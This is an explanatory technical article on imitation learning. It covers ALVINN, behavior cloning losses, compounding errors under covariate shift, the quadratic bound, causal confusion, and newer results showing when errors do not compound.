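# Imitation Learning and How It Fails: Compounding Errors, Experts' Unreproducible Skills, and the Remedies

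## What imitation learning is and why it is used

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system, called the learner, learns to act by copying demonstrations from an expert. The expert may be a person driving a car, a surgeon controlling a robot arm remotely, someone writing sample answers for a chatbot, or another computer program. Engineers have trained vehicles and robots this way since around 1990, and most of a large language model's training is also imitation.

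Imitation learning typically fails in two ways. Small errors can lead the learner into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it is more likely to make further errors. Also, some of what an expert does depends on eyesight, knowledge or computing power that the learner lacks, and more demonstrations cannot make up for that.

### A van that learned to steer

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) as one of the field's earliest and best-known successes. Dean Pomerleau built it at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a modified Chevrolet van. It was a small neural network, a program whose output depends on thousands of adjustable numbers called weights.

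*ALVINN* (1989) by Pomerleau trained the network without a human driver, using 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction. The network then drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* trained the network on a live driver's steering instead. A person drove at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the program adjusted the network's weights to bring its output for each camera image closer to the person's steering. The network could then drive parts of the road it had never encountered, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

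The van can illustrate the field's basic terms. A *state* $s_t$ is the situation at decision $t$, which for ALVINN was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. An *action* $a_t$ is what the system does in that state, which for ALVINN was to steer in one of 30 directions from sharp left to sharp right. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every state, or more generally a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action. ALVINN's output had something like this form. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the 30 output units to form a bell-shaped hill around the right direction and read the hill as a probability distribution. One run of a policy in its environment is a *rollout*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon* $T$. The network processed 25 images per second, so a one-minute drive has a horizon of 1,500.

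Imitation learning differs from ordinary prediction because each action affects the next state. If ALVINN steers slightly wrong, its next camera image will be different, whereas mislabeling one photograph doesn't change which photograph a program receives next.

How well a policy drives is a separate matter from how closely it copies. Theorists express the quality of driving with a *reward* $r(s_t, a_t)$, a number for each decision that is higher when things go well, and they score a whole policy by its expected total over a rollout:

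$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

In imitation learning, the learner sees the expert's actions but not the reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the goal as making $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$ small, where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, $\pi^\star$ is the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the learner's. The expert doesn't have to be good under this definition, because a perfect copy of a bad driver has a difference of zero.

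### The missing lessons in recovery

In the 1989 paper, Pomerleau was already considering training from a live driver. He saw that, besides examples of accurate driving, the network would need examples of getting back to the middle of the road after a mistake, which a competent driver, who stays in the middle, never provides.

In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) used software to create the missing examples of how to recover from steering errors. For each camera image, the program produced 14 altered copies, shifted and rotated to look as though the van were off-center or pointed the wrong way. It then computed, for each copy, the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for. Pomerleau rejected the alternative of having the driver swerve on purpose, because the network would learn to swerve off the road as well as back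 onto it unless somebody switched learning off during every departure and on again for every return. Repeating the maneuver in enough different circumstances would also be slow, and swerving in traffic would be dangerous.

Pomerleau tested the idea on 100 meters of paved bicycle path, after training on a different stretch that ended in a long right turn. A network trained only on the original images soon drove off the right side. One trained with the altered copies as well followed the whole path, on average 29 centimeters right of center, with a standard deviation of 63 centimeters. Adding a buffer of 200 stored examples, which kept the most recent stretch of road from dominating the training, cut those figures to 3 and 15 centimeters. The comparison is weaker evidence about recovery than it appears, because Pomerleau attributed the first network's failure to overlearning the final right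 turn. The altered copies also relied on knowledge from outside the demonstrations, namely the geometry of a camera over flat ground and a simple model of how people steer. For most tasks, nobody can calculate what the expert would have done in a situation the expert never entered.

### Behavior cloning and its losses

Training ALVINN on a driver's recorded choices is an example of *behavior cloning*, the simplest and most widely used form of imitation. The expert's $n$ rollouts give a dataset of states and the actions the expert took in them. The learner has a *policy class* $\Pi$, the set of all policies it can represent (for ALVINN, one for every setting of its weights). Behavior cloning treats the state-action pairs as ordinary labeled data and picks the policy in $\Pi$ that best predicts the expert's actions from the states.

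"Best" depends on how one scores a prediction, and later arguments turn on the choice. The *0-1 loss* is the share of decisions on which the learner's action differs from the expert's:

$$\hat L_{0\text{-}1}(\pi) = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi(s_t^i) \neq a_t^i\right].$$

The *log loss* depends instead on how much probability the learner gave to the action the expert took:

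$$\hat L_{\log}(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i).$$

Suppose the driver turned left. A learner that gave "left" a probability of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.11 on that decision, and one that gave it 0.4 and spread the rest thinly over other directions has a log loss of 0.92. Both have a 0-1 loss of zero, since "left" was their top choice. A learner that gave "left" a probability of 0.001 has a log loss of 6.9, and one that gave it a probability of zero has an infinite log loss.

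Minimizing the log loss on each action also finds the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most probable, which is called maximum likelihood estimation. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms in that sum are the same for every policy, so they do not affect which policy is best.

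A low loss on the demonstrations doesn't show which features a policy relies on. Pomerleau trained the driving network ALVINN on an ill-defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction, but on the way back it swerved from side to side. The network had only weak detectors for the road and had relied on the ditch, which was now on the left.

### Two directions of difference

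When expert and learner both choose with some randomness, the usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given state, with the expert's distribution first, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi^\star(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^\star(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them can change its value. If the expert's distribution comes first, the divergence is an average over what the expert does, so it is large when the learner gives little probability to something the expert often does. Putting the learner's first averages over what the learner does instead, which makes the divergence large when the learner often does something the expert hardly ever would.

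Suppose an expert has to get past a tree in the middle of a track. The expert passes it on the left 49.5% of the time, passes it on the right 49.5% of the time, and hits it 1% of the time. Suppose also that a crude learner can represent only two policies: choosing each of the three actions with equal probability, or going left 98% of the time and taking each of the other two actions 1% of the time.

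| Learner's policy | Left | Straight on | Right | KL, expert first | KL, learner first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Commit to left | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Minimizing the divergence with the expert as the first argument selects the even spread, which covers everything the expert does but hits the tree one time in three. Putting the learner first selects the policy that always looks like something the expert might do but almost never goes right. Osa and colleagues describe this contrast more generally, with the first ordering averaging over the expert's several behaviors and the second concentrating on one of them. The problem also occurs on real roads. Pomerleau found that at a fork, ALVINN could output two widely different directions at once, and the steering often oscillated between them.

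Behavior cloning with the log loss minimizes the expert-first divergence. Averaged over unlimited data, the log loss equals this divergence plus a constant that depends only on the expert, and recorded demonstrations are enough to estimate the loss. The learner-first divergence also requires the expert's probabilities for actions the learner chose, which a human driver cannot readily give but a second language model can. Writers use the labels "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the expert-first divergence "reverse", while most writers use that word for the learner-first one, so it is safer to check which distribution comes first in the formula.

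If the crude learner could have represented the expert's actual distribution, both divergences would have had the same minimum, zero, and the direction would not have affected the ideal answer. A problem is *realizable* when the expert's policy is a member of the learner's policy class, $\pi^\star \in \Pi$, and non-realizable, or *misspecified*, when it is not. More demonstrations cannot make a problem realizable, because they do not change what the learner can represent. ALVINN's network had no microphone, for example, so the policy of a driver who brakes because of a siren is outside its class. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives other typical causes of misspecification: an expert whose choices depend on the whole history while the learner's depend only on the present state, or a powerful teacher model whose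 student is too small.

### Who chooses the situations

ALVINN was trained live in a moving vehicle, but this counts as *offline* imitation because the human drove throughout and so determined which situations arose. In *interactive* imitation (many papers say "online"), the learner drives, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation the learner reaches. DAgger is the best-known algorithm of this kind. Interaction provides the recovery lessons that Pomerleau found missing, but it requires access to an expert during training. Foster and colleagues note that such access can be costly or infeasible, and that offline imitation remains the dominant practice.

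Reinforcement learning does not need an expert. The learner tries actions and shifts toward those that earn more reward. It can in principle outperform any demonstrator, but it has to find good behavior by trial and error, and on a real road the errors can cause crashes. Osa and colleagues see the expert's main contribution as reducing that search, and they cite theoretical work in which imitation needs exponentially fewer samples than reinforcement learning in some problems. Inverse reinforcement learning falls between imitation and reinforcement learning, since it uses the demonstrations to infer the reward the expert was pursuing.

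### Language models as imitators

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In imitation learning terms, the model is the policy, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The environment only appends the chosen token to the text, and the horizon is the length of the text.

Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large amount of existing text, minimizes the log loss on each next token. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that this is a special case of behavior cloning. The expert is the combined population of everyone who wrote the text, and a model of limited size may well be unable to represent it exactly. *Supervised fine-tuning* comes next and uses the same loss on a smaller collection of prompts with written example answers. *Anchored Supervised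 Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it as behavior cloning on expert demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, conclude that imitation makes up most of language-model training.

The language model has the same difficulty as the van. During training it always continues text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own. A clumsy sentence becomes part of the state from which the model writes the next one, just as a clumsy turn of the wheel affected the state from which the van steered next.

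### Why copy at all

People can often do things that they cannot specify. Nearly every adult driver can demonstrate good driving, but a formula for scoring it would have to weigh lane position against comfort, speed, the law and the intentions of a cyclist. Osa and colleagues give knot-tying as another task that experts can easily demonstrate but for which a reward is hard to write. Programming the behavior directly is no easier. According to Santana's *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), it requires hand-built routines to interpret camera and other sensor data, and a mapping from their output to motor commands, often with memory added. Once Pomerleau had a generator of artificial roads, half an hour of training produced a fairly successful road follower. Colleagues at his university had needed many months of algorithm design and tuning to reach a similar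 level with conventional image processing.

Demonstrations are useful even when a task has a clear reward. A win at Go is easy to score, yet the designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, first trained its network on records of human play and then improved it with reinforcement learning.

That order is now common for language models. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, describes supervised fine-tuning as the usual "cold start" before reinforcement learning. Because expert demonstrations are slow and costly to collect by hand, developers often use a stronger language model as the expert. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, gives the same sequence and says that fine-tuning on examples teaches form, while reinforcement learning against a checkable result teaches judgment.

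Robotics also still depends on demonstrations. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) survey policies that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. They list demonstrations gathered across different robots among the main sources of experience for training these policies, along with simulation and feedback from real attempts.

Software agents combine the two settings. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that operates graphical user interfaces, where the state includes the current screen and the action might be a tap on a button. Its developers first fine-tune it to reproduce target responses step by step, to get a stable policy before reinforcement learning begins. One of the four kinds of data they use is corrected actions, meant to teach the model to recover from erroneous states. Pomerleau had noticed in 1989 that a good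 driver's demonstrations lack such recoveries.

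## How small errors compound: covariate shift caused by the learner itself

Machine-learning programs tend to do best on inputs that resemble their training data. *Covariate shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the program encounters in use. The ordinary kind has an outside cause. For example, a van that learned to steer in summer will encounter snow in January however well it steers. In imitation learning, the learner also causes covariate shift itself, even if the world stays the same. The van steers slightly differently from the driver it imitates, so it drifts toward the verge, and its camera takes pictures that good driving never produced.

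In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game from a person's driving. It computed the steering angle as a weighted sum of values from the screen image. Driving on its own, the program failed three or four times per lap. Its error was about as low on held-out data as on the training data, so it had not just memorized the examples. More data did not fix the problem. A weighted sum was adequate for the task, since the interactive method DAgger soon brought the failures close to zero with the same number of expert examples.

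The distribution $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of its decisions that a policy $\pi$ makes in state $s$. Behavior cloning trains a policy to make few errors on the expert's distribution, $d_{\pi^\star}$, but in use the policy's performance depends on its errors on the learner's own distribution, $d_{\hat\pi}$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why engineers can't simply minimize errors on the learner's distribution instead. In a complicated environment, engineers can't calculate that distribution. They can only sample it by running the policy, and every change to the policy also changes the states on which they have to evaluate it.

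### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage this can do. They count costs instead of rewards. Each decision costs between 0 and 1, and $K(\pi)$ is a policy's expected total cost over $T$ decisions. (If cost is 1 minus reward, the learner's extra cost equals the shortfall in reward, $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$.) Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the share of decisions along the expert's rollouts at which the learner would have chosen a different action. Then

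$$K(\hat\pi) \le K(\pi^\star) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Attia and Dayan (2018) set out the proof line by line in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*. It is easier to follow if you picture the expert driving while the learner sits in the passenger seat and names the action it would take at each decision. The expert always takes the same action in the same state.

1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the two disagree at decision $t$. These probabilities average $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$.
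2. Until the first disagreement it makes no difference which of them is driving, because the same actions lead to the same states.
3. The probability of at least one disagreement by decision $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$, since the chance that any of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances.
4. Now let the learner drive alone. If it has made no error by decision $t$, it pays what the expert would have paid there. If it has made one, the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1. The learner's expected cost at decision $t$ therefore exceeds the expert's by at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$.
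5. Adding up over all decisions gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i \;\le\; T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varepsilon_i \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

An ordinary predictor with the same error rate would make $T\varepsilon$ errors in $T$ predictions, each with a cost of at most 1. The second factor of $T$ comes from step 4, where one early error may cause errors in every later decision.

That factor depends on how failures are scored. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the proof to tasks in which only the final outcome counts, with a single loss of 0 or 1 at the end, and the bound falls to $T\varepsilon$. The bound is lower because the maximum loss is 1 instead of $T$, not because the learner drives any better. In both cases, the bound is $T\varepsilon$ times the maximum loss.

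### What the bound means in numbers

Suppose a learner has a probability of 0.0001 of making an error at each decision, and that after its first error it never recovers, so that every step from then on is lost. The expected number of lost steps is the sum, over all decisions, of the probability that an error has already happened:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right].$$

| Decisions in a rollout | Driving time at ALVINN's 25 per second | Chance of no error | Expected errors in ordinary prediction | Expected lost steps without recovery | Bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
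|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 seconds | 99.0% | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 40 seconds | 90.5% | 0.1 | 48 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 36.8% | 1 | 3,679 | 10,000 |

In the 40-second drive, nine rollouts in ten are flawless. The others lose about half the drive each, so the average over all rollouts is 48 lost steps. An equally accurate ordinary predictor averages a tenth of an error over the same number of steps. Making the drive ten times longer multiplies the ordinary predictor's errors by ten and the lost steps by 76. The lost steps would increase a hundredfold, as they nearly do between the first two rows, except that a rollout can't lose more steps than the drive contains.

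This argument depends on the learner never recovering from an error. If it got back on course ten steps after each error, the 40-second drive would lose about one step on average instead of 48. Bagnell therefore recommends reading $T$ in the bound as an effective horizon, such as the time over which one mistake can propagate, rather than as the actual number of decisions.

Recovering by luck barely reduces the number of mistakes. Ross and colleagues report a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. It trains on correct previous items, but in use it must rely on its own output. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes follows if there are two possible items and a slip makes all later output wrong until a second slip happens to reverse it. For 1,000 items and the same error rate of 0.0001, the formula gives 47 mistakes.

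### The worst case

The 48 lost steps are about half of what the bound allows, because errors spread evenly over a rollout leave on average only half of it to spoil. The bound leaves room for something nastier, in which all the errors fall on the first decision. Ross and Bagnell built a small example of this kind, for which the learner's cost, as Ross and colleagues give it, is

$$K(\hat\pi) = (1-\varepsilon T)\,K(\pi^\star) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

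The learner gets the first decision wrong with probability $\varepsilon T$ and is right at every other state the expert visits, so its error rate over all $T$ decisions is $\varepsilon$. It incurs the same cost as the expert when the first decision is right, and the full cost of 1 at each of the $T$ steps when it is wrong. With the numbers used above, one rollout in ten incurs the full cost at every step, and the average cost is 100 if the expert's own cost is zero.

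*Of Moments and Matching* (2021) borrows the example under the name LOOP and explains that the learner can enter a state for which it has seen no demonstration, and may keep making errors there for the rest of the rollout. The paper also describes a second small world, CLIFF, where a single mistake puts the learner in a state that no action leaves. Judah, Fern and Dietterich give a physical example in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, where a bicycle that has tipped too far will crash whatever the rider does. LOOP and CLIFF satisfy the same bound but call for different remedies. An expert could teach the learner what to do in LOOP's unfamiliar state, but no action helps after the fall in CLIFF, so the learner has to get the earlier decision right.

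Lost reward can add up even when the learner never sees anything unfamiliar. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives an example in which the first decision leads permanently to one of two states. The imperfect expert chooses the better state 90% of the time and the learner 85%. Both states appear in the demonstrations. The learner differs from the expert by five percentage points on only one decision out of $T$, so the average difference is tiny, but the consequences last for the whole rollout.

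*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) objects to the 2010 example because behavior cloning solves it perfectly after a single demonstration. The example shows how high the cost of a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ can be, but not whether a sensible learner would end up with that policy. The theorem likewise converts an error rate into a cost without describing how the error rate falls as demonstrations accumulate. Later results that account for the number of demonstrations, or for how easily the expert could recover, narrow the conditions under which errors compound.

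### Causal confusion

Cloned policies also fail in a way that looks different from drifting off the road. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduces this failure with an imagined car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Two identical networks learn from the same drives, one with the full image and the other with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well. On the road, the network with the masked image drives properly, but the one with the full image brakes only when the light is on, because it has learned to treat an effect of braking as the cause. De Haan and colleagues regard it as the telltale sign of this failure that extra information makes the policy worse.

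They reproduced the symptom by adding the expert's previous action to the input of standard test problems. These were MountainCar (an underpowered car has to climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and three Atari games, where the previous action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. The comparison policies had the same network design and demonstrations, but no usable record of the previous action. Every policy reached almost zero error on demonstrations held out from training. Policies without the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed altogether. In Pong, the policies that saw the previous action predicted the expert's held-out moves better than the others but played worse.

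De Haan and colleagues added the cue themselves in those experiments. They also cite a case where it arose naturally, from Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained driving policies in the near-photorealistic game Grand Theft Auto V. One version received the car's recent positions as input and the other did not.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
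| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy that predicted the driver better covered about half the distance. The figures for interventions and collisions vary so much that their ranges overlap, so the table is good evidence that a policy can predict better but drive worse, and weaker evidence of how much worse. History also helps a driver, for instance to judge how fast another car is approaching, so the harm from using it must be fairly large to outweigh the benefits.

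The likely cause is the previous action, which the learner can infer from the car's recent path. Suppose a driver brakes once in 40 seconds, for 4 seconds. At 25 decisions per second, the driver makes 1,000 decisions but changes action only twice, so a rule that always repeats the last action is right 99.8% of the time on recorded driving. A rule that looks for pedestrians and misjudges one image in a hundred is right 99% of the time. Anyone comparing their errors on held-out recordings would pick the first rule. But when that rule drives the car, it starts with the brake off and keeps repeating that action, so it never brakes.

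*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this habit the "copycat problem" and treats it as a widespread special case of causal confusion. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the closely related inertia problem, in which a driving policy that receives the vehicle's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Codevilla and colleagues noted the underlying correlation between a car's speed and the acceleration its driver wants in a 2019 study of the limits of behavior cloning for autonomous driving. A car waiting at a red light is stationary in almost every recorded frame, so "not moving" predicts "don't accelerate" very well until the light turns green.

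### Is causal confusion a separate problem?

De Haan and colleagues hold that the shift between the expert's states and the learner's is often harmful because the learner has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions. The true causes still predict the right action in any state the learner reaches, but a by-product such as the brake light stops predicting it once the expert is no longer driving. They therefore proposed finding the causes by experiment. They trained a single network that could act on any subset of the input features, then tried different subsets in the environment and compared the total rewards. On MountainCar and Hopper, the search settled on the true causes after tens of rollouts. A second version, which asked the expert about selected states instead, helped on the same two problems but not on the Atari games. The successes show that the original demonstrations contained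 enough information to learn from, once the learner could tell which features to ignore.

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) agree that these failures occur but attribute them to covariate shift from feedback, and they argue that explaining them in causal terms adds confusion. Two variables are confounded when their association in recorded data differs from the one an experimenter would find by setting one of them at random, typically because a hidden third variable affects both. Spencer and colleagues found no such hidden variable in the 2019 experiments, since the learner could observe everything relevant. When all variables are visible and unlimited data covers every kind of situation, behavior cloning recovers the expert's policy. They therefore conclude that the failures must come from too little data or from a policy class too narrow to contain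 the expert's policy.

The quadratic bound supports them on this point. If the learner agrees with the expert in every state the expert visits, $\varepsilon$ is zero, and so is $T^2\varepsilon$. Such a learner never leaves the expert's path, whichever features it relies on. The rule that repeats the last action doesn't meet this condition, because it is wrong at the two moments when the driver's action changes. Given enough of those moments, a sufficiently flexible learner would find that pedestrians, not the brake light, explain the changes. Over 1,000 decisions, even an error rate of two in a thousand makes the bound larger than the maximum total cost.

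The experimental evidence is less settled. Spencer and colleagues ran plain behavior cloning on seven standard control problems with 25 demonstrations each, and it usually came within the expert's margin of error. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it scored 4,605 against the expert's 4,487. They also report that when they repeated de Haan and colleagues' experiments with stronger optimization and different model classes, the poor results became reasonable. A year later, however, *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) again added the previous action to the input, and all the existing imitation methods in its comparison failed. Better training may well remove the effect in principle, but researchers who were not specifically trying to remove it kept encountering it.

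### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures to covariate shift and sort imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner will reach. They measure the second with the ratio of the time the learner spends in a state to the time the expert spends there. If an expert driver is near the edge of the road 0.1% of the time and the learner is there 5% of the time, the ratio for that state is 50. Let $C$ be the largest such ratio over all states, and $u$ the most that one wrong action can reduce performance if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

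| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Does the expert visit all the learner's states? | Extra cost of behavior cloning | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Approaches zero with enough data | More data and a broad policy class |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, if rarely | At most the smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$ | The recorded demonstrations plus a simulator |
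| Hard | No | No | Up to $T^2\varepsilon$ | An expert who answers questions during training |

The middle bound assumes that the learner spends at most $C$ times as long as the expert in any state. Its error rate on its own states is then at most $C\varepsilon$, and each error adds at most $u$ to the total cost. Once $Cu$ reaches $T$, this bound is no better than the general one.

For this middle regime, Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE. In its simplest form, the learner drives in a simulator to measure how often it gets into each kind of state, then retrains on the old demonstrations, reweighted to match those frequencies. An example from the edge of the road would count 50 times as much as before. A learner too limited to copy the expert everywhere then uses its capacity on the states it will actually meet, and its performance gap to the expert grows in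 proportion to $T$ if the estimated weights are accurate. Reweighting cannot help in the hard regime, because there are no recordings from the edge of the road.

The scheme explains the mixed record of behavior cloning, which has sometimes worked well despite the theory, but it doesn't show how many real problems belong in each row. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is fairly common in practice. All the standard benchmarks they tried were easy, so they couldn't test ALICE on the kind of problem they had designed it for. Bagnell, a coauthor of the paper, had written in 2015 that assuming the learner can represent the expert is generally far too strict. If he is right, the easy regime occurs mostly in benchmarks.

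### Cues that mislead even with unlimited data

If causal confusion is only covariate shift from feedback, enough data and a rich enough model should cure it. We can test this claim with a cue that would mislead the learner after any number of demonstrations. *CIVIL* (2025) gives an example in which a person teaches a robot to make coffee, and the cup happens to stand next to a bowl throughout the training. The person knows that only the cup matters, but the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

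A million more demonstrations in the same kitchen would not help, because "reach for the cup" and "reach for the place beside the bowl" call for the same action in every one of them. Both rules fit the demonstrations without error, and both work as long as the bowl stays put. If somebody moves the bowl, a robot that has learned the second rule reaches for the wrong place at the start of the rollout, before its own actions have changed what it sees, so feedback plays no part in the failure. ALVINN's reliance on the ditch beside the dirt road was the same kind of problem, because more driving in the same direction would have left the ditch on the right.

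This failure doesn't contradict Spencer and colleagues' guarantee. The guarantee requires every kind of situation to appear in the data, and the demonstrations never show a cup without a bowl beside it. The failure is still covariate shift, but the ordinary kind, caused by a change outside the learner. The causal description is also useful here because it points to the remedy, which is to move the bowl around between demonstrations. Recording more demonstrations with the bowl beside the cup wouldn't help, and neither would lessons in recovering from errors if the bowl stayed there.

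A cue can also reveal the expert's action. Suppose the brake light comes on so quickly that every picture recorded when the driver brakes already shows it. The light then matches the driver's action in every frame, so no amount of data can distinguish a learner that follows the light from one that looks for pedestrians. A learner that follows the light will never brake, because its own light can come on only after it brakes. The quadratic bound does not cover this case, because its proof assumes that the state is determined before the action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a similar shortcut in a robot policy, one part of which could reproduce a term of its training target exactly by copying its input. Copying solved the imitation problem exactly, so more data could not remove the shortcut.

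Spencer and colleagues concede another exception: cloning can fail even with unlimited data if the expert responds to something the learner cannot observe. Their diagnosis is therefore too narrow as a general account, though it is right for the experiments it was meant to explain, where the learner could see everything and the misleading cue was a trace of its own last action.

Researchers have not yet found a general cure for the problem under either name. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* lists recent examples from robotics, including policies misled by distracting objects and general-purpose policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the spoken or written instruction. Each has needed either its own fix or the general but laborious remedy of asking the expert during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another.

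## When errors compound and when they do not

The quadratic bound limits the damage a learner can do at a given error rate, but it does not imply that copying errors compound whenever a task is long. That common conclusion assumes that the error rate stays the same as the task gets longer, that mistakes cannot be undone, and that every action is either right or wrong, as under the 0-1 loss. Whether errors compound also depends on whether the learner can represent the expert's policy.

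### One policy for the whole task

Foster and colleagues showed that the assumption of a fixed error rate fails under three conditions: the problem is realizable, the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner minimizes the log loss. Let $R$ be the largest total reward a rollout can earn, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $n$ the number of demonstrations. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

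$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon $T$ does not appear in the bound. If the reward depends only on the outcome, so that $R = 1$, the guarantee is the same for any task length. If every decision can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon. The standard guarantee for behavior cloning with the 0-1 loss had an extra factor of $T$ in both cases. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner loses less than 1% of the maximum reward, whether a rollout has 100 decisions or 100,000.

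A simplified version of the argument shows why the length of a drive does not matter. Suppose every policy is deterministic, and one candidate would go wrong somewhere in one drive out of ten, however many decisions a drive contains. Each demonstration has a one-in-ten chance of exposing this candidate by showing the expert doing something it would not have done. The chance that 100 demonstrations all fail to expose it is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Even with 1,000 such candidates, the chance that any of them goes unexposed is below 3%.

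That calculation assumes the expert is driving, but we need to know how well the learner does when it drives. As in the proof of the quadratic bound, the drive goes the same way under either driver until the two first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement during a drive is the same for both. At worst, the learner loses the entire reward $R$ on every drive with a disagreement, so its shortfall is at most $R$ times that chance.

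The full proof replaces the counting of survivors with a distance between two distributions over complete rollouts, the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(P,Q) = \sum_{\tau}\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ runs over all possible rollouts. Minimizing the log loss makes this distance small, and four times the distance is at least the chance of a disagreement.

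The proof shows that the shortfall doesn't compound even if a single mistake can ruin a whole rollout, so irreversible mistakes alone are not enough to cause compounding. The share of rollouts containing a mistake must also grow with the horizon. A learner that can represent the expert avoids this growth if it has enough demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues also proved that the 0-1 loss gives a guarantee similar to the log loss's if all the policies are deterministic and training reaches zero errors on the demonstrations. The two losses differ when training stops short of the best policy. An excess 0-1 loss of $\varepsilon$ can lower the learner's reward by up to about $RT\varepsilon$, while an excess log loss of $\varepsilon$ lowers it by at most about $R\varepsilon$. This comparison somewhat overstates the log loss's advantage, because the first $\varepsilon$ is an average per decision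 and the second is a total over the rollout. If the learner had the same excess log loss on every decision, the total would grow with $T$.

### Tests of the theorem, and its exceptions

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks whose length they could vary. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right, and in BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots down enemies. The researchers recorded an expert network for 50 to 500 decisions, scaled the rewards so that the expert's total averaged 1, and trained a new network of the same design on the recordings. In Walker2d, the learner's shortfall hardly changed as the task got longer. In BeamRider it shrank, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples to learn from.

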